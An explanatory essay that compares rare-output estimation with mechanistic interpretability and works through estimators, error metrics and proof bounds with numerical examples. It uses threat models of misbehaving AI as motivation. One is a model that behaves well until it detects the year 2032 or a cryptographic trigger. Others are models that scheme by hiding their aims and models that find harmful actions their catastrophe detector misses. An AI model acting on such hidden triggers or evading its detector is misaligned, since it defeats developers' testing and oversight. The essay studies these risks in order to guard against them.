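# What partial success is worth in rare-output estimation and in mechanistic interpretability

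## What rare-output estimation and mechanistic interpretability each try to deliver

Rare-output estimation and mechanistic interpretability are AI safety research programs that both address the difficulty of predicting how a neural network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process. For a large network, nobody can tell from reading the weights what it will do, so developers judge it mostly by its outputs on the inputs they have tried.

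Rare-output estimation, also known as low probability estimation, aims to calculate how likely a model is to produce a given kind of output when that probability is too small to measure by running the model. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network's internal parts produce its behavior, usually to find explanations that people can read.

### The probability of a rare output

The formal problem has three ingredients, which Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out as follows. An input distribution $D$ is a rule that says how likely each input is. A model $M$ turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$. A yes-or-no property $C$ takes the value 1 on the outputs of interest and 0 on all others. The task is to estimate efficiently

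$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

The probability depends on $D$. The same model might misbehave once in a trillion ordinary office requests but once in a thousand requests from a determined attacker.

Wu and Hilton deliberately keep their experiments small. The inputs are short strings of random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), the models have one to four layers, and the property is that the model's top choice for the next token is some particular token. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk on the same work, Hilton uses "tree" as the example. The experiments use tokens whose probability of being the top choice is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The same range appears in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

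The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is the main group behind the version of rare-output estimation that reads a network's internals. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from September 2024, illustrates the intended use with a powerful engineering assistant that must never suggest, say, building a doomsday device. Here $C$ is a catastrophe detector, which labels each suggested action as catastrophic or not. ARC's default plan is to build the detector from a weaker, trusted AI system that gets more time than the assistant, can question the assistant about parts of its plan, and flags whatever it does not understand. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify. The definition has to be this narrow because the scheme works only if a harmless model would practically never trigger the detector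 by accident.

The detector is an obvious weak point. A model much cleverer than its detector might find harmful actions that the detector doesn't flag, and then even a perfect estimate would be for the wrong event. ARC concedes that it doesn't know how to build a detector with the properties it needs. It has still put most of its effort into the estimation problem, which it considers more likely to fail.

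Naive sampling runs the model on $N$ random inputs and counts how often the event occurs. This works when the true probability $p$ is well above $1/N$. When $p$ is well below $1/N$, the count is almost always zero, since the chance of seeing no event is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$. In a billion runs, an event of probability $10^{-10}$ has about a 90% chance of never occurring, and one of probability $10^{-20}$ will almost certainly not occur. The count is therefore usually zero for both, though the first event is ten billion times as likely as the second. A count of zero supports the claim that $p$ is probably below about $3/N$, but it doesn't show how far below.

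One reason such small probabilities matter is that a model may handle far more inputs in use than in testing. A failure with probability $10^{-10}$ will happen about a hundred times in a trillion uses. The other reason, and the main one for Hilton, is distribution shift, a change in the inputs that a model receives. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. If the year appears to be earlier than 2032, the model behaves exactly as its developers want; otherwise it does something completely different. The bad behavior almost never appears in tests before 2032 but becomes normal from then on.

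Testers could feed such a model forged newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. Estimation makes the testers' job easier because they need only a distribution that contains some convincing forgeries, such as articles in which the president's name and other details vary at random. A tiny fraction of these might convince the model, and the estimator has to detect that fraction. The method still works only if the distribution gives the trigger some probability. ARC's tail-risk post acknowledges that a model could wait for an input that testers cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Hilton's partial answer is to describe the distribution implicitly ("all inputs that solve this puzzle") and hope that an estimator can use that description.

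### Estimating without finding an example

One family of methods still searches for bad inputs. Importance sampling draws more often from inputs likely to cause the event and then reweights the count. If the tester draws some dangerous input a thousand times as often as $D$ would, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, but the method is useful only if the event occurs in the sample. Wu and Hilton give an example where it won't, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a standard cryptographic scrambling of the input into 256 bits. Finding an input that yields a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate, because one can treat the hash as random and answer $2^{-256}$.

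That shortcut applies the idea ARC started from. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, studied a rule of thumb that mathematicians use constantly. When they know nothing about how two events are related, they estimate the probability of both by multiplying the two probabilities. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability of roughly $1/\ln N$. Treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of twin primes up to $N$, and the known corrections raise this by only about 30%. The same reasoning applied to $x$ and $x+1$ gives just as many pairs, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. Such an estimate is a best guess that may have to be abandoned when someone notices a new relationship between the events.

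Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would take in arguments of this kind and revise its estimate as new ones arrived. They explain in an appendix that they were motivated by machine learning, and in particular by failures too rare to sample. In 2024, the tail-risk post and Wu and Hilton's paper extended the idea to neural networks. In a simple version called activation extrapolation, the researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the rare event's probability. This gives an estimate even if none of those inputs causes the event.

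ARC's later work aims for a stricter kind of estimate, a mechanistic one, which is deduced from the network's weights and structure without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives an example that shows how strict the requirement is. A network reads $n$-bit strings, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator must give $100/2^n$, which counts the hundred observed 1s and keeps the average of 0 for the remaining inputs, because no reason has been found why they should resemble the hundred. If the network does always output 1, the estimator has to be shown why. ARC uses the term "advice" for the extra information about the network's structure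 that the estimator would receive along with the weights.

Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In another example from the same post, the detector fires only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million in total. But if the conditions tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

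Full success in rare-output estimation would let developers train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, while a second process adjusts the input distribution to raise it. Developers today use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model on them, but this does nothing about inputs that the search misses. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hoped-for sequence, which is to watch training for structure as it forms in the weights, turn that structure into advice for the estimator, and optimize the model against the resulting estimate. ARC hopes that producing the advice will take no more compute than training the model, which would roughly double the total compute.

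### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Mechanistic interpretability has a less uniform goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes it as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Researchers work from the network's internal values, called activations. At each layer, a language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers (512 in the small models Wu and Hilton used).

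A feature is a direction or unit in these values that represents a recognizable property of the input or output. ARC's tail-risk post describes a hypothetical "lethality" feature, which would presumably be high on text about things that can kill. According to the post, such a feature could be very important for predicting catastrophe but almost useless for modeling the network's typical behavior.

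A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable piece of a model's computation. Suppose a text mentions "Clara Webb" and later repeats "Clara". In many language models, one component attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A second component then uses those records to find the word that followed the earlier "Clara", and raises the probability that the next word is "Webb". The two components form a circuit for continuing repeated phrases.

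Features are unlabeled and may not correspond to single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a few active features at a time. Given a sentence about a poisonous mushroom, it might replace the 512 numbers with half a dozen active features out of many thousands. A researcher who looked at other texts that activate these features might name three of them "fungi", "poison" and "warnings". A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from the internal values. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher could record the internal values for a thousand true and a thousand false sentences and train the classifier to separate the two groups. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

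Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have different aims. The ambitious aim is to reverse engineer a network fully, recovering its whole algorithm much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. The pragmatic aim, which part of the field turned to in 2025, is to build useful tools, such as a probe that triggers an alarm or a feature that gives an auditor something to investigate, whether or not anyone understands the rest of the network. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) divides interpretability by whether a method is strong enough to train against. Christiano considers interpretability that meets this standard closely related to ARC's own work, and groups the less ambitious kinds with research on detecting misalignment and on how models generalize.

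Full success in mechanistic interpretability would be an account of the model's reasoning. In Hilton's example, a reader of that account would see the check for 2032 and the branch it controls, and could have the branch removed. The reader would not need to define a catastrophe in advance, as an estimator requires, and might notice dangers that nobody had thought to include in a detector. But a person can understand a branch and still not know whether it will fire once in a million inputs or once in a trillion.

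### Understanding by algorithms and understanding by people

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC writes that almost all other interpretability research aims for "a partial, human understanding of neural nets", while ARC aims for "full, algorithmic understanding". The explanation ARC has in mind is a formal object that an algorithm takes as input. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC gives up readability because it expects networks to contain mathematical structure far too complex for people to take in, a doubt that Christiano and colleagues had already raised in 2022. ARC's estimates also lack the certainty of a proof, which could establish an upper bound on the true probability. They may be too high or too low.

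The two aims differ less than the wording suggests. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* expresses tentative optimism that likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough for ARC's plans, and warns that obstacles to one program probably have counterparts in the other. Hilton would go further and grade any explanation by how well it lets someone estimate probabilities.

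ARC's idea of full understanding is closer to knowing enough structure to answer the question at hand than to accounting for every accident in the weights. If a network's output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, the explanation should identify those 10, and the estimator can then work through their 1,024 combinations. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* also says that good explanations for every aspect of a model's behavior will probably be out of reach, and proposes to concentrate on the behaviors that could be catastrophic. Even this more limited understanding remains a hope for trained networks, because the method in ARC's main result of 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, relies on the weights being random, as they are before training.

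ARC's phrase applies "partial" only to the human side, but an estimator can also have only part of the structure it needs. Many people would consider this much worse, because a correctly explained circuit stays explained however obscure the rest of the network is, whereas a probability computed from half the relevant structure may be wrong by an unknown factor and may reassure people who ought to be worried. Are they right, and what is each program worth if it only half succeeds?

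## What it means for each program to half succeed

A research program can fall short in several ways, some more harmful than others. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* divides ARC's most ambitious goal into three parts: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and producing estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. ARC could achieve some of these and not others. For example, its 2026 result on random networks produces good estimates, but those networks have no learned structure to find.

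### Ways of falling short

A program may cover only a few behaviors, which does little harm as long as everyone knows which ones. An interpretability team might explain how a model continues repeated phrases but not why it refuses some requests. An estimator might work only for events as simple as "the next token is 'tree'". Wu and Hilton call their own single-token events unrealistic, because a developer who feared a particular token could filter it out. The outputs that worry people span long stretches of text or many actions.

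A program may also cover the right behavior and get it wrong. An estimate can be off by a factor of two or of a billion, and an explanation can be inaccurate too. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model on the task it is supposed to explain, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that most methods for finding circuits don't rigorously guarantee this. Even a small change to the input can break the match. So when a circuit is called "correctly explained", the explanation has often been shown to hold only for the inputs someone tried.

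The methods may work only on small models. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, an importance-sampling method that scores each input token separately did better on the smaller models, while one that accounts for interactions between tokens did better on the larger ones. A method's advantage on a small model can therefore disappear as models get larger.

Rare-output estimation methods may work only on artificial inputs. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, which gives strings that hardly any user would type. Studying the weights can't show how often real users ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. As ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* points out, the only way to learn that is to measure it. ARC tentatively proposes learning about the inputs from samples and reserving strict mechanistic analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing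 has shaped the world's data that way. ARC has spent very little time on the details.

Finally, a method may pass every test and still not be guaranteed to work on the next case. This is true of most circuit discovery methods and, by design, of ARC's estimates.

A developer can easily see that a method works only on small models or artificial inputs, and can decline to use it elsewhere. Inaccuracy and unnoticed gaps are more dangerous, because people may act on the result.

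### The case for preferring partial explanations

The view that partial interpretability keeps its value while a partial estimator misleads rests on an argument along these lines:

1. A person can explain one circuit correctly without explaining the rest of the network.
2. Each correct explanation is useful by itself, because someone can use it to find or repair a fault. More explanations therefore bring more benefit.
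3. The probability of a bad output adds up all the ways in which that output can come about, so it depends on the whole network.
4. An analysis that misses one of those ways can give a number far from the truth, and nothing about the number reveals the omission.
5. So half of an interpretability program is worth something like half of the whole, while half of an estimator may be worth nothing, or less than nothing if people trust it.

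Premise 3 is arithmetic. Premise 4 describes a problem already known to engineers who test self-driving cars and other physical systems in simulation. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that it arises in a very simple case. A random number follows the standard bell curve, and a failure occurs if it is very high or very low. The tester knows only about the high failures and concentrates the sampling there.

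Suppose failures lie above 5 and below −4. The tester samples from a bell curve centered on 5, so about half the draws are failures, and after reweighting the estimate soon settles near $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The true probability is about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, more than a hundred times higher, because the low failures are much more common than the high ones. The tester's sampler produces a number below −4 only about once in $10^{19}$ draws. Importance sampling is still right on average, but only because that one draw would carry an enormous weight. In any real experiment the results agree closely with one another, so the standard reliability check, which is based on their spread, doesn't reveal the error.

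Arief and colleagues conclude that popular general-purpose search methods can underestimate a risk in the same way, without the tester noticing. The tester can fix this by locating every important region of failures, but *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that doing so can take a prohibitive amount of computation when the inputs have many dimensions, as a language model's inputs do.

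Premises 1 and 2 are weaker than they look. *A Mike's-Eye View* considers someone who reasons that a single neuron can't be deceptive, analyzes a model one neuron at a time, and concludes that the model isn't deceptive. The approach fails because deception "lives in how the components interact". ARC concludes that its own estimators have to break a network into simple pieces that can't combine to produce behavior none of them shows alone. The same problem applies to circuits, since correctly explaining a hundred circuits individually doesn't explain what they do together.

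### Three routes to one bad output

Even if the explanations can be combined, their value depends on what they leave out. Suppose a customer-service model sometimes reveals another customer's address, and three non-overlapping kinds of query can cause this.

| Query that causes a leak | Probability per query | Expected leaks in ten million queries | Known to the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged staff message | $10^{-4}$ | 1,000 | No |
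| Mixture of two languages | $10^{-6}$ | 10 | Yes |
| Corrupted attachment | $10^{-8}$ | 0.1 | Yes |

Adding up the known routes gives a probability of $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 10 leaks in ten million queries. The true probability is about $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$, or about 1,010 leaks, so the estimate is 100 times too low.

An interpretability team with the same knowledge would understand exactly why mixed languages and corrupted attachments cause leaks. If it repaired both faults perfectly, the number of leaks would fall from about 1,010 to 1,000, a reduction of 1%.

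The two failures are the same size because both depend on the share $s$ of the true probability $p$ that the known routes account for. The estimate is $sp$, and perfect repairs to those routes remove a fraction $s$ of the events. Here $s$ is 0.01. If the analysts had missed only the corrupted attachments, the estimate would have been right to within about 0.01%, and the repairs would have removed 99.99% of the leaks. The number of circuits or routes found is a poor guide to $s$, which depends on how much probability the missing routes carry.

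In one respect, half succeeding is worth more in estimation than in repair. If the analysts know routes that carry half the probability, their estimate is too low by a factor of two, which is an excellent result for a quantity that might have been $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-20}$. The repairs still leave half the leaks in place.

As the common view holds, the repairs still work, while the prediction of 10 leaks is false. But this difference comes from what each team claims. The estimators would have been right if they had said only that the probability is at least $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$, and the interpretability team would have been wrong by a thousand leaks if it had announced that the model no longer leaks addresses. Like interpretability, an estimator that works by finding routes could also show developers what to repair, as Hilton suggests with the example of three neurons that would cause the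 bad output if they all fired at once.

The example also makes premise 4 look stronger than it is, because naive sampling would expose the omission. In 100,000 test queries the analysts would expect 0.1 leaks and see about 10. Sampling limits how probable a missed route can be, but not the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. If every probability in the table were a hundred million times smaller, the estimate would still be 100 times too low, but 100,000 test queries would almost certainly show no leaks. Whether the factor of 100 then matters depends on the number of uses and on whether a change in the inputs could make forged staff messages common.

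The missing routes are disproportionately rare ones, because ordinary testing tends to find the common ones. The tools for looking inside networks have their own bias. ARC's tail-risk post observes that the data used to train a sparse autoencoder will probably contain no catastrophic inputs, so the autoencoder may not learn the features that matter for catastrophes. A commenter under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of ARC's plans, raises a similar worry about the explanations ARC wants to give its estimators. An explanation of limited size has to leave things out. If the search for explanations favors whatever accounts for the model's good performance, it may leave out scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them, because scheming contributes nothing to that performance. Both programs therefore risk omitting the part that most needs explaining.

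### When rare conditions occur together

An analysis can include every part of a mechanism and still miss how the parts are related. For example, multiplying the probabilities of the three one-in-a-million conditions in ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives $10^{-18}$, but this estimate holds only if the conditions are independent.

Let the conditions be that the engineering assistant's suggestion involves a toxin, spreads something in a public place, and conceals the plan from the authorities. Each is rare, but a request that leads to one may well lead to the others. Suppose that a tenth of the suggestions involving a toxin also spread something in public, and that a tenth of the suggestions with both features also involve concealment. The probability is now

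$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-8},$$

which is ten billion times the estimate. Over a hundred million uses, the independent calculation predicts a one-in-ten-billion chance of any catastrophe, while the true expected number is one.

Measuring each condition separately can't distinguish the two cases, because each condition may have an overall probability of one in a million in both. Measuring pairs of conditions would help. A hundred million runs would contain about a hundred suggestions involving a toxin, and about ten of them would also spread something in public. If the conditions were independent, the expected number of suggestions that do both would be 0.0001, so even one would be a strong warning.

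The possible error from assuming independence grows with the number of conditions. ARC's tail-risk post describes a hypothetical detector that fires when 20 features are active at once. If each is active on one input in a hundred and they are independent, the probability that the detector fires is $10^{-40}$. But if each feature after the first is active half the time when all the earlier ones are, the probability is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

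An estimator can also make this error when it doesn't track how a value was computed. The same post describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer computes the function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time and can't analyze the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips, so it estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5. That is wrong by only a factor of two, but if a network made thirty such checks with unrelated functions and output 1 only when all of them passed, the same method would put the probability of a certain event at about one in a billion.

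The difficulty also arises outside ARC's thought experiments. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) studied a method that estimates how often an AI agent will complete a hard task by dividing the task into subtasks. They found that its estimates varied less than those from naive sampling but were biased, and repeating the calculation does not remove that bias.

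The common view is better supported here than it was with the leaks. Because the catastrophe needs all three conditions, a team that reliably stopped the assistant from suggesting concealment would prevent every catastrophe of this kind. The team wouldn't need to know how the conditions are correlated, or even how the assistant comes to suggest toxins. Incomplete knowledge can therefore be enough for a complete repair while leaving the estimate wrong by a factor of ten billion. When there are alternative routes to a failure, overlooking one harms the repair as much as the estimate.

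ARC acknowledges the risk in *A Mike's-Eye View*, which says that an estimator built on assumptions of independence "could have terrible performance". ARC replies that when such an assumption fails, some argument always explains why, and an estimator could use this argument as advice. Even if that is true, it helps only when someone finds the advice, and nobody can tell from an estimate of $10^{-18}$ alone whether an important piece is missing.

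### Finding faults and ruling out the rest

Showing that a model has a fault takes much less knowledge than showing that it has no others. One verified route to a leak proves that leaks can happen, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. If the analysts also know the probabilities of several routes that don't overlap, the sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a leak. In the customer-service example, the lower bound is $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$, which would be too low by a factor of 100 if it were presented as an estimate.

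An upper bound requires a limit on leaks from the queries that the analysts don't understand. If they could show that all these queries together cause leaks with probability at most $u$, the total would lie between $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.01 \times 10^{-6} + u$. Discovering another tiny route raises the lower bound slightly but doesn't reduce $u$. Sampling can provide a statistical value for $u$. If ten million test queries produced no leaks outside the known routes, the analysts could take $u$ to be about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, with 95% confidence. A much lower limit would require many more runs or an argument about the model's structure.

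Partial understanding can put an upper limit on how often a catastrophe occurs if it identifies something that every catastrophe requires. The detector in ARC's example fires only if the suggestion involves a toxin, which happens one time in a million. The catastrophe therefore can't be more frequent than that, however the three conditions are correlated. This bound is a hundred times the true value of $10^{-8}$, but it is valid and uses only one of the conditions.

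Arief and colleagues build their method on the same idea. They approximate the set of dangerous inputs with a larger set that contains all of them and some harmless ones, so its probability is an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous input. A smaller set that contains only dangerous inputs gives a lower bound. They consider the upper bound more important for judging risk and use the lower one to see how wide the gap is. If the classifier that draws the outer boundary is weak, the upper bound is too high but still correct, which is a much better way to half succeed than an undetected underestimate.

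But the guarantee depends on the assumption that any input more extreme than a dangerous one is also dangerous. This is plausible for some physical systems. For example, if a self-driving car hits the vehicle ahead when that vehicle brakes hard, it will also hit it when that vehicle brakes harder. Text inputs have no comparable ordering from less to more extreme.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computation it takes to prove a guarantee about a model when the explanation of how it works is incomplete. The team trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number that gets the most attention. The models are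 right 99.92% of the time on average.

Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the model's mechanism to write much shorter proofs. One takes about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and guarantee about 70%, 35% or practically nothing, depending on how they bound the effect of the unexplained parts.

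The guarantees are weak even though the model has only one layer, its makers understand it almost completely, and their explanation is good by the field's usual standards. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, which their explanation treats as unimportant, average accuracy barely changed. But a proof can't assume that small unexplained effects will cancel out. It has to allow for all of them pushing toward the wrong answer, and these allowances accumulate from one component to the next. The true error rate is about 0.08%, but the proof, which guarantees 95.3% accuracy, shows only that the error rate is below 4.7%. An upper bound that loose is useless for a catastrophe with a probability of $10^{-8}$.

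Researchers have since obtained guarantees for other properties of circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses techniques from network verification to find circuits that provably stay faithful across a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovered circuit will stay the same after a limited number of edits to the examples used to find it, but only for a specific threat model and set of examples. These results make partial explanations more dependable, but they don't bound the probability of a bad output arising elsewhere in the network.

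Neither an incomplete explanation nor an incomplete estimate proves that the model has no other faults. The explanation is safer mainly because people are more likely to read an estimate such as $10^{-18}$ as a statement about the whole model.

### Small errors that say nothing

Some estimators come with a mathematical guarantee about their error, but the guarantee may be too weak to matter for rare events. The usual measure is the squared error, the square of the difference between the estimate and the truth, averaged over repeated attempts. Take an event with a true probability of $10^{-8}$. A program that ignores the model and always answers zero has a squared error of

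$$(0 - 10^{-8})^2 = 10^{-16}.$$

Naive sampling with 10,000 runs has a squared error of about

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{10{,}000} = 10^{-12}.$$

Measured by squared error, a program that always answers zero is ten thousand times better than sampling. Sampling also gives an estimate of zero in all but about one attempt in ten thousand. In that one attempt, the event occurs once and the estimate is $10^{-4}$, which is ten thousand times too high. This rare overestimate accounts for nearly all of sampling's squared error. Always answering zero has the lower error until sampling has a budget of about a hundred million runs, enough to expect the event to occur once.

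ARC defines its current target by squared error. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. For an event of probability $10^{-8}$, always answering zero is at least as accurate as sampling by this measure at any budget below about a hundred million runs. ARC requires the estimator to match sampling at every budget, so always answering zero eventually fails, but only at budgets where sampling itself becomes informative. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure to exploit. For rare events, the program's value depends entirely on that improvement over sampling.

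ARC's algorithm for random networks has a similar limitation. It guarantees a limit on additive error, the distance between the estimate and the truth, but only on average over the possible weights. An additive error of 0.001 is very good if the true value is 0.3, but if the true value is $10^{-8}$, the same guarantee allows an estimate of zero or $10^{-4}$. The averaging is a second weakness, since a network that training has made dangerous may be far from average.

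Arief and colleagues therefore require a small relative error, which compares the mistake with the true probability. They ask that an estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfy

$$\Pr(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon p) \le \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate must fall within 50% of the true probability at least 95% of the time. If $p = 10^{-8}$, it must lie between $0.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so always answering zero fails. By the paper's formula, eight billion runs of naive sampling would be enough.

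Wu and Hilton also score estimates by a ratio. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the penalty is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a penalty of zero. The penalty depends only on $p/q$, so an estimate that is wrong by a given factor has the same penalty whether the event has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The penalty is larger for underestimates than for overestimates. An estimate 100 times too low, like the one in the customer-service example, has a penalty of about 94, compared with about 3.6 for one 100 times too high. As $q$ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit.

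## How accurate the estimators built since 2022 are

ARC's first algorithm for predicting a network's outputs without running it was cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues described in an appendix to their 2022 paper. It keeps a short statistical summary of the network's internal values and drops everything else. Most of ARC's later estimators work similarly, and the size of their errors depends largely on what they drop.

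### Passing statistics through the layers

The simplest summary is the mean of each neuron (a single unit in a layer). A better one adds each neuron's variance, which measures how widely its value spreads, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two neurons rise and fall together. Third-order statistics describe lopsidedness and three-way relationships, and higher orders continue the series. A cumulant is what remains of such a statistic after subtracting whatever the lower orders already explain. For two neurons with values $X_i$ and $X_j$, it is the covariance:

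$$\kappa[X_i, X_j] = \mathbb{E}[X_i X_j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

If the network's values follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), all their cumulants above the second order are zero. An algorithm that stops at the second order therefore treats the values as Gaussian.

Each layer of a simple network first multiplies the incoming values by the weights and adds up the results. The algorithm handles this step exactly. If the incoming values have means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, and the weights form a matrix $W$, the sums have means $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^\top$. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm has to approximate this step because a finite list of cumulants doesn't determine a ReLU's output.

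An estimator that keeps only each neuron's mean and standard deviation can be far off on rare events. Suppose a neuron's value follows the standard bell curve before the ReLU. Afterwards, half its values are zero, its mean is about 0.40 and its standard deviation is about 0.58. If the next neuron copies this value, the probability that the copy exceeds 3 is 0.00135, because the ReLU leaves positive values alone. The estimator fits a new bell curve to the mean and standard deviation and gets about 0.0000042, which is about 320 times too low, because the new curve doesn't reflect the distribution's long upper tail and lack of a lower one. If the true tail were shorter than a bell curve's, the same method would overestimate the probability.

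In a wide network with random weights, the next neuron adds up hundreds of such values instead of copying one. Their irregularities largely cancel, so the sum's distribution is close to a bell curve and the approximation improves, but this isn't guaranteed in trained networks.

### Rare tokens in small language models

In ARC's first experiments, Wu and Hilton tested four methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions. These included random hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish words, fragments of Python code, and capital letters after "He screamed:". For each model and distribution, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) and chose up to 256 target tokens that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They used these frequencies as the true probabilities, although the lowest are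 based on only about four occurrences each.

Each method could then run the model about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times, and naive sampling with that many runs would miss most of these tokens.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples the token at each input position separately, favoring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score.

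The other two use activation extrapolation. The simpler one records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, fits a bell curve to the shortfall, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the shortfall is zero. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), applies ARC's presumption of independence. For each input, QLD records the 512 numbers in the model's last internal representation and splits them into the component along one chosen direction and everything else. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every input, as though the two were independent. The 65,536 real inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the target token.

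How much this helps depends on how much each part contributes to the event. If the token appears when both parts are moderately unusual, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples, while naive sampling needs $1/p$. For a probability of $10^{-8}$, that means 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If the token depends on one part alone, recombining the parts doesn't help.

The methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which Wu and Hilton's ratio-based penalty is infinite. They therefore adjusted every estimate $x$ with the formula $ax^c + b$. They chose the three constants separately for each method and distribution to minimize the penalty, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. The baseline, which stands in for naive sampling, was the best single guess for all tokens. As a check, they repeated the scoring with the squared error of the logarithm and found the same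 pattern. That second score translates into a typical factor by which the estimates missed the truth:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the shortfall | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

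So on the four-layer model the best method was typically wrong by a factor of about five, and QLD by about nine. Both improve modestly on guessing. The adjustment also makes every method look more accurate than it is, because it uses the true probabilities of similar tokens. A developer worried about an output that nobody has seen would have to calibrate the estimator on something else.

Accuracy varied widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model, the random walk did very well on a prompt where the model has to continue a pattern, with a penalty of 0.55 against 2.50 for the fixed guess. It improved on the fixed guess by much less on hexadecimal characters, with 2.08 against 2.48. QLD did fairly well on English words (1.57 against 2.70) but hardly beat the fixed guess on the pattern prompt or the hexadecimal characters.

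Neither score shows whether the adjusted estimates ran high or low overall. The raw estimates of zero were too low, since every target token had appeared in the larger run. Importance sampling is right on average, so a few large overestimates must balance its many underestimates, and a bigger budget reduces both. But when Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then leveled off, still behind the importance-sampling methods. They conclude that the two parts of the representation are not independent enough. As with the engineering assistant's three conditions, dependence makes the estimate too low if extreme values in the two parts tend to occur together, and too high if they tend to exclude each other.

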